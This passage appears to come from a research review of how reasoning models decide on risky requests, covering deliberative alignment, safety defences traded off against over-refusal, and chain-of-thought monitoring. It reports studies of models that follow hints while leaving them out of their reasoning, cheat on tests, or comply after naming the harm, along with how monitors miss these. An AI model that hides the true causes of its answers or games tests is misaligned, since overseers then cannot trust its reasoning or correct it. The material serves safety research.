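Ri and colleagues also compared responses with and without thinking. For each prompt, they sampled 32 responses of each kind and labelled each set by its majority. The two labels matched for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the pool.

An unchanged label is evidence only of the mild kind of stability, since the model may still use its thinking when thinking is available. The majority rule also misses changes that don't flip the majority, such as a rise in the refusal rate from 55% to 95%. A change in up to 30% of prompts is also not negligible.

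With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4 tended to comply more, which helped on harmless prompts and hurt on harmful ones. GPT-OSS 20B refused more, with the opposite result. No model improved on both. Ri and colleagues found much the same when they counted any change in the refusal rate, however small, though Phi-4 was a mild exception. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point also changed little. Thinking therefore changes some of these choices, but mainly by making a model more or less willing to help overall, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

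### When the text changes sides

Reasoning about a risky request sometimes switches from arguments for refusing to arguments for helping, or the reverse. To find out whether these switches matter, Ri and colleagues took 500 prompts, half of them harmful, and sampled four reasoning texts for each. Three language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. In a check, all three labels matched for 64% of the sentences and all three differed for only 1.3%.

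For each change of stance, the researchers cut the text after the last sentence with the old stance and again after the last sentence with the new one. They sampled 100 final responses from each cut and compared the refusal rates:

shift = s × (q_after − q_before)

where s is +1 if the text turned towards refusal and −1 if it turned towards compliance. If the text turns towards refusal and the refusal rate goes from 0.30 to 0.75, the shift is +0.45. A positive shift means that the outcome moved the way the text did.

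Only 15 to 34% of the texts contained a change of stance. Of those changes, 71 to 92% had no statistically significant effect, and Ri and colleagues call these performative. About three-quarters of all changes came when the refusal rate was already at most 5% or at least 95%.

| Model | Changes of stance per text | Changes with a significant effect per text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 |
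| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Olmo's texts changed sides more than four times as often as GPT-OSS 20B's, but changes that had any effect were only about twice as common. The number of visible changes is therefore a poor guide to how much a model is deliberating.

A finding of "no significant effect" doesn't rule out an effect, because with 100 responses on each side and a refusal rate near 50%, a shift has to reach about 14 percentage points to be significant. The test also makes the model answer as soon as the new stance ends, so it misses any influence on the thinking that would have followed. For example, a sentence that raises a doubt might matter only because the model goes on to examine it. Resampling the rest of the thinking, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did, would capture that influence.

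When a change of stance had a significant effect, it moved the outcome in the stated direction 87 to 98% of the time. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also found that the reasoning text and the outcome tend to agree. On most prompts, the reasoning models it examined never explored a harmful line of thought. When they did, their final answers tended to become more harmful too, and they seldom used the exploration to reach a better-judged safe response.

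## Can training make models deliberate about safety?

Most of the models Ri and colleagues tested used their thinking to become more or less willing to help, rather than to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Better training might change that. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method, used for its o-series reasoning models, that teaches a model written safety rules and trains it to reason over them before answering. OpenAI attributed unsafe answers and needless refusals partly to models having to respond instantly, and partly to their having to infer the rules from labelled examples.

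### How deliberative alignment works

The training has five steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Collect safety-related prompts and sort them by category. Add the written rules for the category to each prompt, and have the model reason and answer.
3. Have a second model, which can see the rules, score the results. Discard the poor ones.
4. Remove the rules from the prompts and train the model to reproduce the remaining reasoning texts and answers. It now has to cite rules it can't see, so it has to learn them.
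5. Apply reinforcement learning. The model answers more prompts, the second model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

No one has to write or label the reasoning. In OpenAI's main example, a user asks, in a simple letter cipher, how to take payments that the police can't trace. The model o1 decodes the request, works through the relevant policy and refuses.

The method assumes that the written reasoning changes the decision, which OpenAI's 2024 results don't test. In those results, o1 complied with fewer jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and refused fewer harmless prompts than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training, and the comparison can't show how much it gained from learning the rules in training and how much from reasoning over them at run time.

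OpenAI kept the method for GPT-5 in August 2025 but changed what it rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe models trained to choose between a full answer, a partial answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

r = h × s

where h is the helpfulness of the response and s its safety, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a fully helpful but dangerous answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a careful partial answer has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6.

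Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final response, so the reward is the same whether the model reached a good response by reasoning or had chosen it beforehand. Training on this reward can improve the reasoning only where the reasoning affects the response.

Yuan and colleagues also trained two otherwise matched models, one with this reward and one to refuse or comply. Human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's responses safe and 87% of the second's. The reviewers found the first model's response more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. Both models could reason, so the test compares two training goals and provides little evidence about the value of deliberation. It does show that "refuse or comply" is too coarse a description of a model's options. A model might decide immediately to help partially, then use its reasoning to work out which details to omit.

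GPT-OSS 20B, one of Ri and colleagues' four models, had been through deliberative alignment, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Its outcome could still be predicted from its first thinking token about as well as the other models' outcomes could. It changed stance less often than the other models, but a larger share of its changes affected the outcome. Nobody can say whether the training caused these results without comparing the model to a version that skipped it.

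### Nine defences on the same models

Ri and colleagues then tested nine published methods for making reasoning models safer. Three add text while the model is thinking, and six retrain it. The table gives the attack success rate followed by the over-refusal rate, in percent. Lower is better for both.

| Method | What it does | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
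| PSR | Adds regular self-reflection during thinking | 86.9 / 6.1 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 29.8 / 42.7 |
| SafeRemind | Adds safety reminders at uncertain points | 80.8 / 11.0 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 21.3 / 49.2 |
| SafePath | Starts the thinking with a short safety phrase | 68.2 / 13.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 |
| STAR-1 | Trains on 1,000 examples of reasoning over policies | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
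| SafeKey | Trains the model to produce a key safety sentence | 56.3 / 28.0 | 52.7 / 33.5 | 71.0 / 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | Trains on reasoning with a harm assessment | 57.0 / 37.8 | 53.5 / 39.2 | 54.6 / 46.7 |
| ThinkSafe | Trains on the model's own safety reasoning | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | Rewards safety analysis that matches the risk | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |
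| STAIR | Rewards structured safety reasoning | 53.8 / 45.3 | 47.5 / 38.8 | 26.4 / 68.6 |

Most of the methods lowered one error rate and raised the other. ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its over-refusal rate from 6.0% to 44.6%. STAR-1 raised GPT-OSS 20B's attack success rate from 26.5% to 71.7% and lowered its over-refusal rate from 44.9% to 14.8%. Training on a thousand outside examples may have overwritten some of OpenAI's safety training, though the experiment doesn't test this.

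A simple way to check whether a method improved the model's judgement is to subtract its refusal rate on harmless prompts from its refusal rate on harmful ones:

gap = (100 − attack success rate) − over-refusal rate

A model that refuses at random has a gap of 0. Qwen3-8B starts at 7 points and reaches 25 with ThinkSafe and 30 with RAPO. Part of that rise doesn't require better judgement, because a model that refuses almost nothing can't treat harmful and harmless prompts very differently. We can estimate how much by assuming that the model gives each prompt a harm score and refuses those above a threshold, and that the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. Given Qwen3-8B's original error rates, changing the threshold alone could then raise the gap to at most about 17 points.

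By this rough estimate, ThinkSafe and RAPO made Qwen3-8B somewhat better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. RAPO improved Olmo-3-7B-Think even more, raising its gap from 8 to 32 points, against a ceiling of about 10. Ri and colleagues' conclusion that the defences mostly move models along the trade-off is therefore slightly too negative for these cases, although Olmo refused half of the harmless prompts after RAPO. RAPO also made GPT-OSS 20B worse on both measures. With each of the three methods that add text, Phi-4 refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones.

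The added text also reduced the signs of deliberation. Ri and colleagues again counted all changes of stance and, separately, those that significantly moved the outcome. Across the three methods and four models, 22 of the 24 counts fell. With SafePath, changes that significantly moved the outcome fell from 0.10 to 0.07 per text in Qwen3-8B, from 0.19 to 0.03 in Olmo, from 0.14 to 0.05 in Phi-4 and from 0.09 to 0.05 in GPT-OSS 20B. With SafeRemind, however, they rose to 0.13 in GPT-OSS 20B.

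Fewer changes of stance are not necessarily a bad sign, since a model that recognised every harmful request immediately would have no reason to change. But most of these models still made many errors, and a safety phrase at the start seems to have pushed the whole text towards refusal instead of prompting the model to examine the request more closely.

Among the retrained models, the effect depended on the source of the training texts. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which use the model's own texts, left the outcome as predictable at the first token as before and reduced meaningful changes of stance. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use texts from other sources, lowered the first-token AUC by 0.11 on average. They also reduced changes of stance overall but largely preserved the meaningful ones, so a larger share of the remaining changes were meaningful. This was the closest any method came to increasing deliberation,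 though the lower AUC could also mean that the outcomes had become more random.

### A verdict in the second sentence

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that reasoning models comply with harmful requests because of the order in which they reason. The models tested were almost perfect at classifying requests as harmful but complied with them anyway. Training on maths and code had taught them to restate a problem and then solve it, with no step for deciding whether to decline. Telling a model to consider harm first was not enough; one model wrote that a sexist email would be unethical and illegal, and then drafted it.

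Their method, R1-ALT, trains models on reasoning with an extra step. The model writes one sentence restating the request and a second on whether it is harmful and why, then either stops or solves the problem as usual. The main training set has about 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The table gives results for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with the 7-billion-parameter model first in each cell. Compliance is the average over six sets of harmful prompts, and the last column is average accuracy on maths and coding.

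| Training | Compliance with harmful requests | Over-refusal | Maths and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 / 83.5% | 0 / 0.4% | 72.6 / 58.1% |
| Immediate refusal, no reasoning | 6.8 / 10.6% | 29.2 / 18.8% | 55.8 / 54.1% |
| R1-ALT | 14.3 / 4.8% | 31.6 / 14.0% | 69.5 / 59.8% |
| R1-ALT without the harm assessment | 31.5 / 15.6% | 18.8 / 19.8% | 71.5 / 59.4% |
| R1-ALT without the restatement | 1.7 / 1.6% | 20.4 / 14.0% | 70.5 / 56.3% |
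| R1-ALT with 3,000 examples | 10.4 / 4.7% | 2.4 / 2.4% | 70.5 / 58.7% |

The harm assessment matters, since compliance at least doubled without it. But the models complied least when the assessment came first, with no restatement before it, and training them to refuse without any reasoning achieved most of the same reduction. The benefit seems to come more from giving an explicit verdict early than from weighing the request at length. R1-ALT's main advantage over immediate refusal is that the models stay good at maths and coding.

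With 3,000 examples, compliance with harmful requests and over-refusal are both low, which is the best evidence here that training can improve safety without a large rise in over-refusal. But the result depends on the training mix. When half of the 1,000 examples were harmless, over-refusal was 2% or less, but compliance with harmful requests was back above 73%. With no harmless examples, the models refused about 84% of harmless prompts.

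The over-refusal figures also come from XSTest, a different set of harmless prompts from the one Ri and colleagues used. In their tests, R1-ACT, an earlier method that has the same first author as R1-ALT and also adds a harm assessment, raised over-refusal on all four models and attack success on three. R1-ALT might do better, but showing that would require testing it on the same prompts and models.

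### Training the choice before the thinking

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refuse harmful requests much more often with thinking switched off. With their method, PreSafe, they try to carry that caution over to the same models with thinking switched on, instead of training the models to deliberate about harmful requests.

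They first train a small text classifier to predict which requests a safer model would refuse. The safer model can be the same model without thinking. The classifier then gives each training prompt a refusal probability. During training, a linear layer reads the average of the reasoning model's hidden states over the prompt and tries to predict that probability. The total loss is

L = L_task + λ L_align

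L_align is the error of that prediction. L_task trains the model to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason as usual about harmless ones. The linear layer works like a probe, but its errors are also used to update the model, so the prompt's hidden states come to carry a clearer refusal signal. Chen and colleagues discard the layer after training.

PreSafe cut the attack success rate for six models on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, from 26–67% to 3–7%. On the harder WildJailbreak prompts, the rate fell from 51–64% to 14–25%. Accuracy stayed about the same in the two models tested on maths and science.

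An ablation on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B tests how much the early signal matters. With λ set to 0, the model trains on the same responses but without the linear layer. On the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, this lowered the attack success rate only from 64.4% to 53.6%, while the full method lowered it to 18.8%. On the open requests in StrongReject, the rate was 11.2% with λ set to 0 and 5.4% with the full method. Shaping the model's state before it reasons therefore accounted for much of the reduction on disguised requests, while ordinary training on refusals was nearly enough for open ones.

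Chen and colleagues report that the trained models refused 7 to 14% of harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The test gives little evidence about how the models handle harmless requests that look dangerous, where a choice made before any reasoning is most likely to be wrong.

### When the same prompt leads both ways

Deliberative alignment can also leave a model undecided after it has read the prompt. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six ordinary chat models, of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on rule-based reasoning from teacher reasoning models. They then sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. Many prompts that got an unsafe response in a single attempt got mostly safe responses across the eight samples.

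For those prompts, the outcome depended on something the model wrote after reading them, so its choice wasn't fixed before the reasoning. But this isn't evidence that the model weighed the choice carefully. It may have drifted one way or the other, as with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose outcome could depend on the wording of one opening sentence.

Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the unsafe responses to behavior left over from the original chat model. They run each response through the versions of the model from before and after training, and keep the response whose two last-token hidden states have the lowest cosine similarity. This reduced the attack success rate by 28 to 35% of its original value on three sets of harmful prompts, and by 22 to 48% in models that had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

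The selection lowered scores by 7.6% on school maths and 11.4% on general knowledge, measured before reinforcement learning. Choosing the response least like the original model's could also easily favour refusals, and neither test would show whether the model refused more harmless but alarming requests.

### Harm that the model has to piece together

An early choice works best when the harm is plain from the request. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested requests whose harm isn't plain. They split each of 100 harmful requests into pieces, none of which stated the whole. They placed the pieces in a prompt of up to 64,000 tokens, mostly unrelated text from books, and ended it with a neutral instruction to combine the information. A model can recognise the harm by the end of such a prompt only if it has put the pieces together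 while reading.

When the harmful request appeared in one piece, an average of 95 to 100% of responses across 15 models did not fully carry it out, depending on prompt length. When the models had to assemble the request, the average was 55% with no extra text and 42% at 64,000 tokens.

The models could usually piece together the divided requests. GPT-OSS 20B answered 95 to 100% of harmless requests divided in the same way. But at 64,000 tokens, on the version that required it to infer a missing link, only 40% of its responses to harmful requests were safe.

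More reasoning helped a great deal here. The table gives the share of safe responses for GPT-OSS 120B at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Length of prompt | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces only | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

Fu and colleagues also read the reasoning texts of GPT-OSS 20B on prompts of 16,000 tokens. The model assembled the request without recognising it as harmful in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. It noted the harm and complied anyway in 20.3% of cases at low effort and 10.0% at high effort.

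This is much stronger evidence for run-time deliberation than any from the tests on openly stated requests. Both GPT-OSS models had been trained with deliberative alignment, and their safety on this task depended heavily on how long they reasoned. But Fu and colleagues did not report how often the models refused the harmless versions at each level of effort, so some of the improvement could have come from the models becoming more cautious in general.

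Safety training aimed at reasoning models helped only partly. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave safe responses to 34% of the divided requests, which rose to 82% with a trained version of SafePath and 55% with STAR-1. Over-refusal on XSTest also rose, from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePath and 36.4% with STAR-1. Running the harmless divided requests through the two trained models would help show whether they had recognised the harm or were just refusing more requests of all kinds.

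### Does early commitment make the training useless?

If a model chooses before it thinks, training it to reason about safety might seem pointless. That doesn't follow, because the training changes the model that makes the early choice. When a model learns to reproduce a prompt x, a reasoning text r₁ to rₙ and an answer a, the loss it minimises is

loss = −Σₜ log p(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) − log p(a | x, r₁, …, rₙ)

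The model uses the hidden states of the prompt to predict each later token, so every term in the training loss depends on them. Predicting a sentence such as "this request breaks the rule on privacy" is easier if those states already represent the breach. Training on reasoning text could therefore improve the choice the model makes before it starts reasoning, even if the reasoning made no difference at run time.

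PreSafe shows that training the prompt's states directly can make a model refuse more harmful requests, but not that rule-citing reasoning is a good way to train those states. The immediate-refusal models that In and colleagues studied learned to refuse without such reasoning, so the reasoning would have to produce a better early choice than training on answers alone does.

An experiment could separate the two effects by training two copies of one model on the same prompts and final answers, but including the rule-citing reasoning for only one copy. Both copies would then answer harmful and harmless prompts, with thinking on and with thinking off. The invented figures below are the average of the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate, in percent, for two possible results.

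| Trained on | Result 1: thinking off | Result 1: thinking on | Result 2: thinking off | Result 2: thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 40 | 38 | 40 | 38 |
| Reasoning and answers | 25 | 23 | 39 | 23 |

In both results, the trained model performs equally well with thinking on. In result 1, nearly all of its improvement remains with thinking off, so the training improved the early choice. In result 2, the improvement disappears with thinking off, so the model needs to reason at run time. The comparison of R1-ALT with immediate refusal by In and colleagues comes close to this design, but it changed the training text and the run-time text together.

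Both copies should also train on some prompts with thinking switched off, because a model that has always reasoned may behave oddly when it can't. A third copy could train on reasoning that cites rules unrelated to the request, to test whether the content matters or only the extra text. Giving the reasoning-trained copy a text written by the answers-only copy would test whether it depends on the content of its own reasoning.

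The test prompts should include requests that the model can recognize as harmful only by combining details. If all the requests are openly harmful, the model's early choice could be good enough to hide any benefit of reasoning, and result 1 would appear even in a model that deliberates well when it needs to.

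## What can an overseer learn by reading the reasoning?

Developers also use reasoning text to watch what their models are doing. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists this monitoring as one of several layers of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural tests and code review. A monitor, which can be a person or a second model, may want to learn any of three things from the text:

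- what the model will conclude, before it acts;
- why it reached that conclusion;
- whether it intends to do something bad, such as cheat on a test.

If a model commits to an answer early but keeps weighing options in its text that it has already ruled out, as DeepSeek-R1 did on MMLU, a monitor meant to identify the conclusion early will be delayed. The answer or tool call still reveals the conclusion eventually, so an overseer who can hold back an action until the model has finished loses only the time and money spent on the extra text.

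An overseer can more easily miss the reasons behind an answer. Suppose a model settles on Mercury at once and then writes that no planet orbits closer to the sun. If that fact led it to choose Mercury, it has given its real reason, though only after deciding. If it chose Mercury because the user hinted at it, the same sentence leaves out the cause, and the reader can't tell. The model decided equally early in both cases, so the omission misleads the reader, not the timing.

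Whether a monitor can catch bad intent depends on how much reasoning the bad act takes. A model can't plan a long fraud in a single pass through its layers, so parts of the plan will probably appear in the text. Agreeing with a mistaken user takes no planning, and the model could decide to do so before it writes anything.

### Answers that follow a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied answers whose cause the text leaves out. In what they call motivated reasoning, a model takes its answer from a hint and then argues for it as though the hint were not there. To find such cases, they gave a model each multiple-choice question without a hint, and then once for every option with a hint towards that option. If the hint favours B, nearly all pairs of answers fall into three categories:

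| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Category |
|---|---|---|
| C | B | Motivated |
| C | C | Resistant |
| B | B | Aligned |

The hint was a sentence saying an expert favoured the option, a fake earlier reply in which the model chose it, or an XML tag marking it as correct. The models were Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on and two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The fake reply produced motivated answers most often and the tag least often. Models resisted hints most on algebra problems and followed them much more often on common-sense questions.

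Motivated and aligned responses are hard to tell apart because both end in the hinted option. For the expert and tag hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin first removed every text containing "hint", "expert" or "metadata", then compared two detectors, a monitor and a probe. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, read the hinted prompt, the whole reasoning text and the answer, and scored how likely the hint was to have changed the answer. The probe used one hidden state, taken either just before the reasoning or at its end.

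This probe is more flexible than a single direction. It measures how similar a new state x is to each training state x′,

K(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)) / L)

and predicts a label from a weighted sum of these similarities. The matrix M determines which differences between states matter, and training adjusts it over ten rounds. L sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. In most comparisons, this probe did better than a linear one, especially before the reasoning.

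The probe that read the model's state before any reasoning had about the same AUC as the monitor that read everything. At the end of the reasoning, the probe beat the monitor clearly on Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin on Llama. The early probe's AUC for distinguishing motivated cases from both aligned and resistant ones ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

In one example, Qwen3-8B chose A on a science question but switched to B when a tag marked B as correct. Its reasoning argued for B without mentioning the tag. The monitor classified the answer as unaffected by the tag, but the probe classified it as affected, with a score of 0.954.

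The comparison gives the probe an advantage. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, was the smallest model in a family from August 2025 and is very weak by current standards. It also worked from a description of the task, whereas the probe learned from thousands of labelled examples. A stronger monitor could solve the question itself and suspect the hint's influence whenever the model defended a wrong option that the hint had suggested. The study therefore shows that hidden states contain evidence of the hint's effect, but it doesn't show that a good monitor would miss that effect.

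The early result also does not show that the model had already decided to follow the hint. Every response in the comparison with the monitor ends in the hinted option, so the probe is not predicting the answer. It may be detecting that the hint conflicts with the option the model would otherwise favour. An overseer would want to know about that conflict, but it can exist while the model is still undecided.

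Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to read which option the hint named. On MMLU questions with the expert hint, probe accuracy at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance (25%) in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. Accuracy at the end was also high when the model had not followed the hint, so the probe was not just reading the answer about to appear.

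The dip in the middle is weaker evidence, because a probe on a single mid-sentence token can easily miss information. The model can attend to the hint's tokens at any later point, so the hint may still be influencing the reasoning.

### When reasoning undoes the hint

Reasoning seems to protect a model from a wrong hint mainly when the model can work out the answer for itself. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) added a wrong hint, such as "I think the answer is B", to questions that a model had answered correctly without one. They say the model caves when it switches to the hinted option. The table gives the caving rate for Tulu-3-8B, an open chat model, after each of its last two training stages. The earlier stage trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and the final stage rewards answers that a program can check.

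| Training stage | Questions | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Arithmetic | 79% | 19% |
| Preference training | Knowledge | 88% | 63% |
| Final reinforcement learning | Arithmetic | 90% | 1% |
| Final reinforcement learning | Knowledge | 96% | 65% |

Redoing a sum gives a model new evidence against the hint, whereas trying again to recall a fact adds little, and the hint may now influence what the model recalls. This explanation fits the figures, although the arithmetic and knowledge questions may also differ in other ways.

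Gupta and colleagues ran a keyword search on 109 reasoning texts in which Tulu-3 and another model family, OLMo-2, had given in to a hint on knowledge questions. The search flagged two texts, but neither referred to the hint, so a monitor would have found almost nothing in the 109 texts. Earlier work that they cite found that reasoning models mention such hints more often than other models do, but still in a minority of cases.

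The hint's influence was much easier to find inside the models. In three models that answered immediately, resetting eight attention heads to their values without the hint reversed 69 to 92% of the switches, pooled over four kinds of hint. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. This experiment confirms that a small part of the network can carry the influence of a hint the model never mentions, but it doesn't show how a hint acts through written reasoning.

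Reading the reasoning therefore works poorly as oversight on knowledge questions. The model tends to settle on an answer early, and its reasoning often neither corrected nor revealed the hint's effect.

### The case for monitoring

The main argument for reading the reasoning applies to harder tasks. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons it can work. Some tasks require so many dependent steps that a model can't complete them without writing, which they call the necessity to think out loud. Models also tend to write out reasoning they don't strictly need, which they call the propensity to think out loud. Models caught cheating in tests have written phrases as plain as "Let's hack".

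Necessity is a stronger reason than habit to expect a model's planning to appear in its reasoning, because a change in training could remove a habit. If the worst harms require long planning, the model will have to put some of that planning into the text. Ordinary reinforcement learning also rewards the final answer and not the reasoning, so it puts less pressure on the reasoning to look good.

Evidence on task difficulty supports the first step of this argument, since models worked out parity and multi-step sums as they wrote.

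How hard a task must be before a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on the model, and the best models can answer longer and longer questions without doing so. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, would need evidence that the model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning.

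Korbak and colleagues also concede that a task can require a model to write out some of its reasoning but not all of it, so the part a monitor needs may be missing. They leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

### Necessary reasoning that leaves out a cause

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues tested that gap directly in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). They gave models hard classification problems, such as diagnosing one of ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. They removed one fact, for example the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis.

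Let p₁ be the probability of the correct diagnosis after reasoning with the fact included and p₀ the probability without it. If p₁ is larger, then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is a minimum estimate of the share of correct responses that the fact influenced. It assumes that adding the fact doesn't make the model less likely to reach the diagnosis by other routes. If p₁ is 0.50 and p₀ is 0.38, R is 0.24. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether each reasoning text used the fact in its argument. The monitorability score is the share of texts that did, divided by R and capped at 1. If only 2% of the texts used the fact, the score would be 0.02 / 0.24, or about 0.08.

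To rule out post-hoc reasoning, Bürger and colleagues kept only cases in which the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when it had to answer immediately, so it needed its reasoning to reach the answer. They sampled reasoning texts in batches of 1,000 to estimate the probabilities.

On the thyroid problems, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct responses on average, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never used either fact in its written arguments. Results for age and sex were similar on a second set of medical problems.

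The facts mostly acted through the reasoning. Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, cut it off where the answer had settled, and added the fact to the prompt without changing the reasoning. This produced only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. The fact had to be present while the model reasoned to have most of its effect, but the reasoning didn't mention its role.

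*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which discusses the separate benchmark MonitorBench, reports that hints that mainly affect the final answer are harder to monitor than conditions that shape the reasoning along the way. The thyroid results show that shaping the reasoning isn't enough to make a fact easy to monitor, because the fact can slightly affect many steps without being the subject of any of them. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for. They cite earlier experiments, probably of this kind, in which monitoring was nearly perfect.

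This seriously limits the case for monitoring, but it may apply less to deliberate misconduct than to bias. A patient's sex can influence a diagnosis without any planning, whereas a long act of sabotage would require steps devoted to it. The experiments covered only harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters. A model could also get a perfect score by calling every fact influential.

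*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring a text's legibility and its coverage, meaning whether it contains the steps a reader needs to reach the answer. But a clear and complete argument for a hinted answer could score well on both without mentioning the hint.

### A monitor can misread what is there

Even when the text contains everything a monitor needs, the monitor may judge it badly. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, grade other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect.

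For DeepSeek-14B, the jury matched the human label on 42% of analyses, while labelling every analysis as correct would have matched 53%. Across three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, it accepted a claim that hidden null characters would make a program write past the end of its memory. That overflow can't happen, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

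The task was hard for people too. Two human experts agreed with each other only moderately, but far more than the jury agreed with either of them. The jury's failure would remain even if every sentence reflected the model's actual reasoning, so early commitment does not explain it.

Li and colleagues also found that a monitor's success may not depend on the reasoning. In a second experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after an authority's hint, but a simple rule that used only the final answers did just as well. Tests of a monitor therefore need to compare it with the same monitor given only the prompt and answer.

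### Adding a probe

If the text can leave out a cause that the hidden states still carry, an obvious remedy is to run a probe alongside the monitor. Chan and colleagues compared how well probes and monitors predict from the reasoning whether the final response to a harmful request will be safe. The table gives F1 scores for a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of requests.

| Detector | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
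|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses at the overall rate | 27 | 24 | 33 |
| ModernBERT, trained on the text | 44 | 32 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Harm classifier, reading the text | 52 | 52 | 59 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 69 | 71 | 74 |

The text misled readers because reasoning about a harmful request often mixes warnings with plans to help. In one example, the model wrote that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, and then gave the instructions. Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 texts. Those who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they relied on irrelevant features such as length.

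The probe had better information, but it also had the advantage of reading the last state of the reasoning, when the model may already be preparing to write "I'm sorry" or its equivalent. Its lead was less consistent on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A harm classifier that read the text paragraph by paragraph slightly beat it on one and clearly beat it on the other (61 against 54), measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible cutoff.

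When the text contains the relevant information, a probe may add nothing. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a security analysis included steps such as tracing the flow of data. The probes reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.98, but classifiers that read the same text did about as well. A probe is most useful for things the model doesn't write down, such as the effect of a hint.

Another difficulty is that most of a probe's alarms can be false when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a hint improperly changes 1 in 100 answers, and a probe catches 70% of those cases but wrongly flags 30% of the rest. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.77, within the range Mirtaheri and Belkin found for probes applied before reasoning. Among 10,000 answers, the probe would flag 70 of the 100 affected ones and 2,970 others, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. An overseer could still use such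 a probe to choose which answers to examine more closely. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if asking the model to try again takes little compute.

Probes also need labelled examples of the behaviour, access to the hidden states, and retesting when the model changes. A probe's alarm comes without a reason that a person could check. A monitor that reads the reasoning can flag a suspicious sentence, so it is better to use both than to replace one with the other.

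### Training models to stop once they have the answer

A developer could also train the model to write less after its answer has settled. Parekh and Goyal (2026) did this in *Drop the Act*, using a probe to filter the rewards in reinforcement learning.

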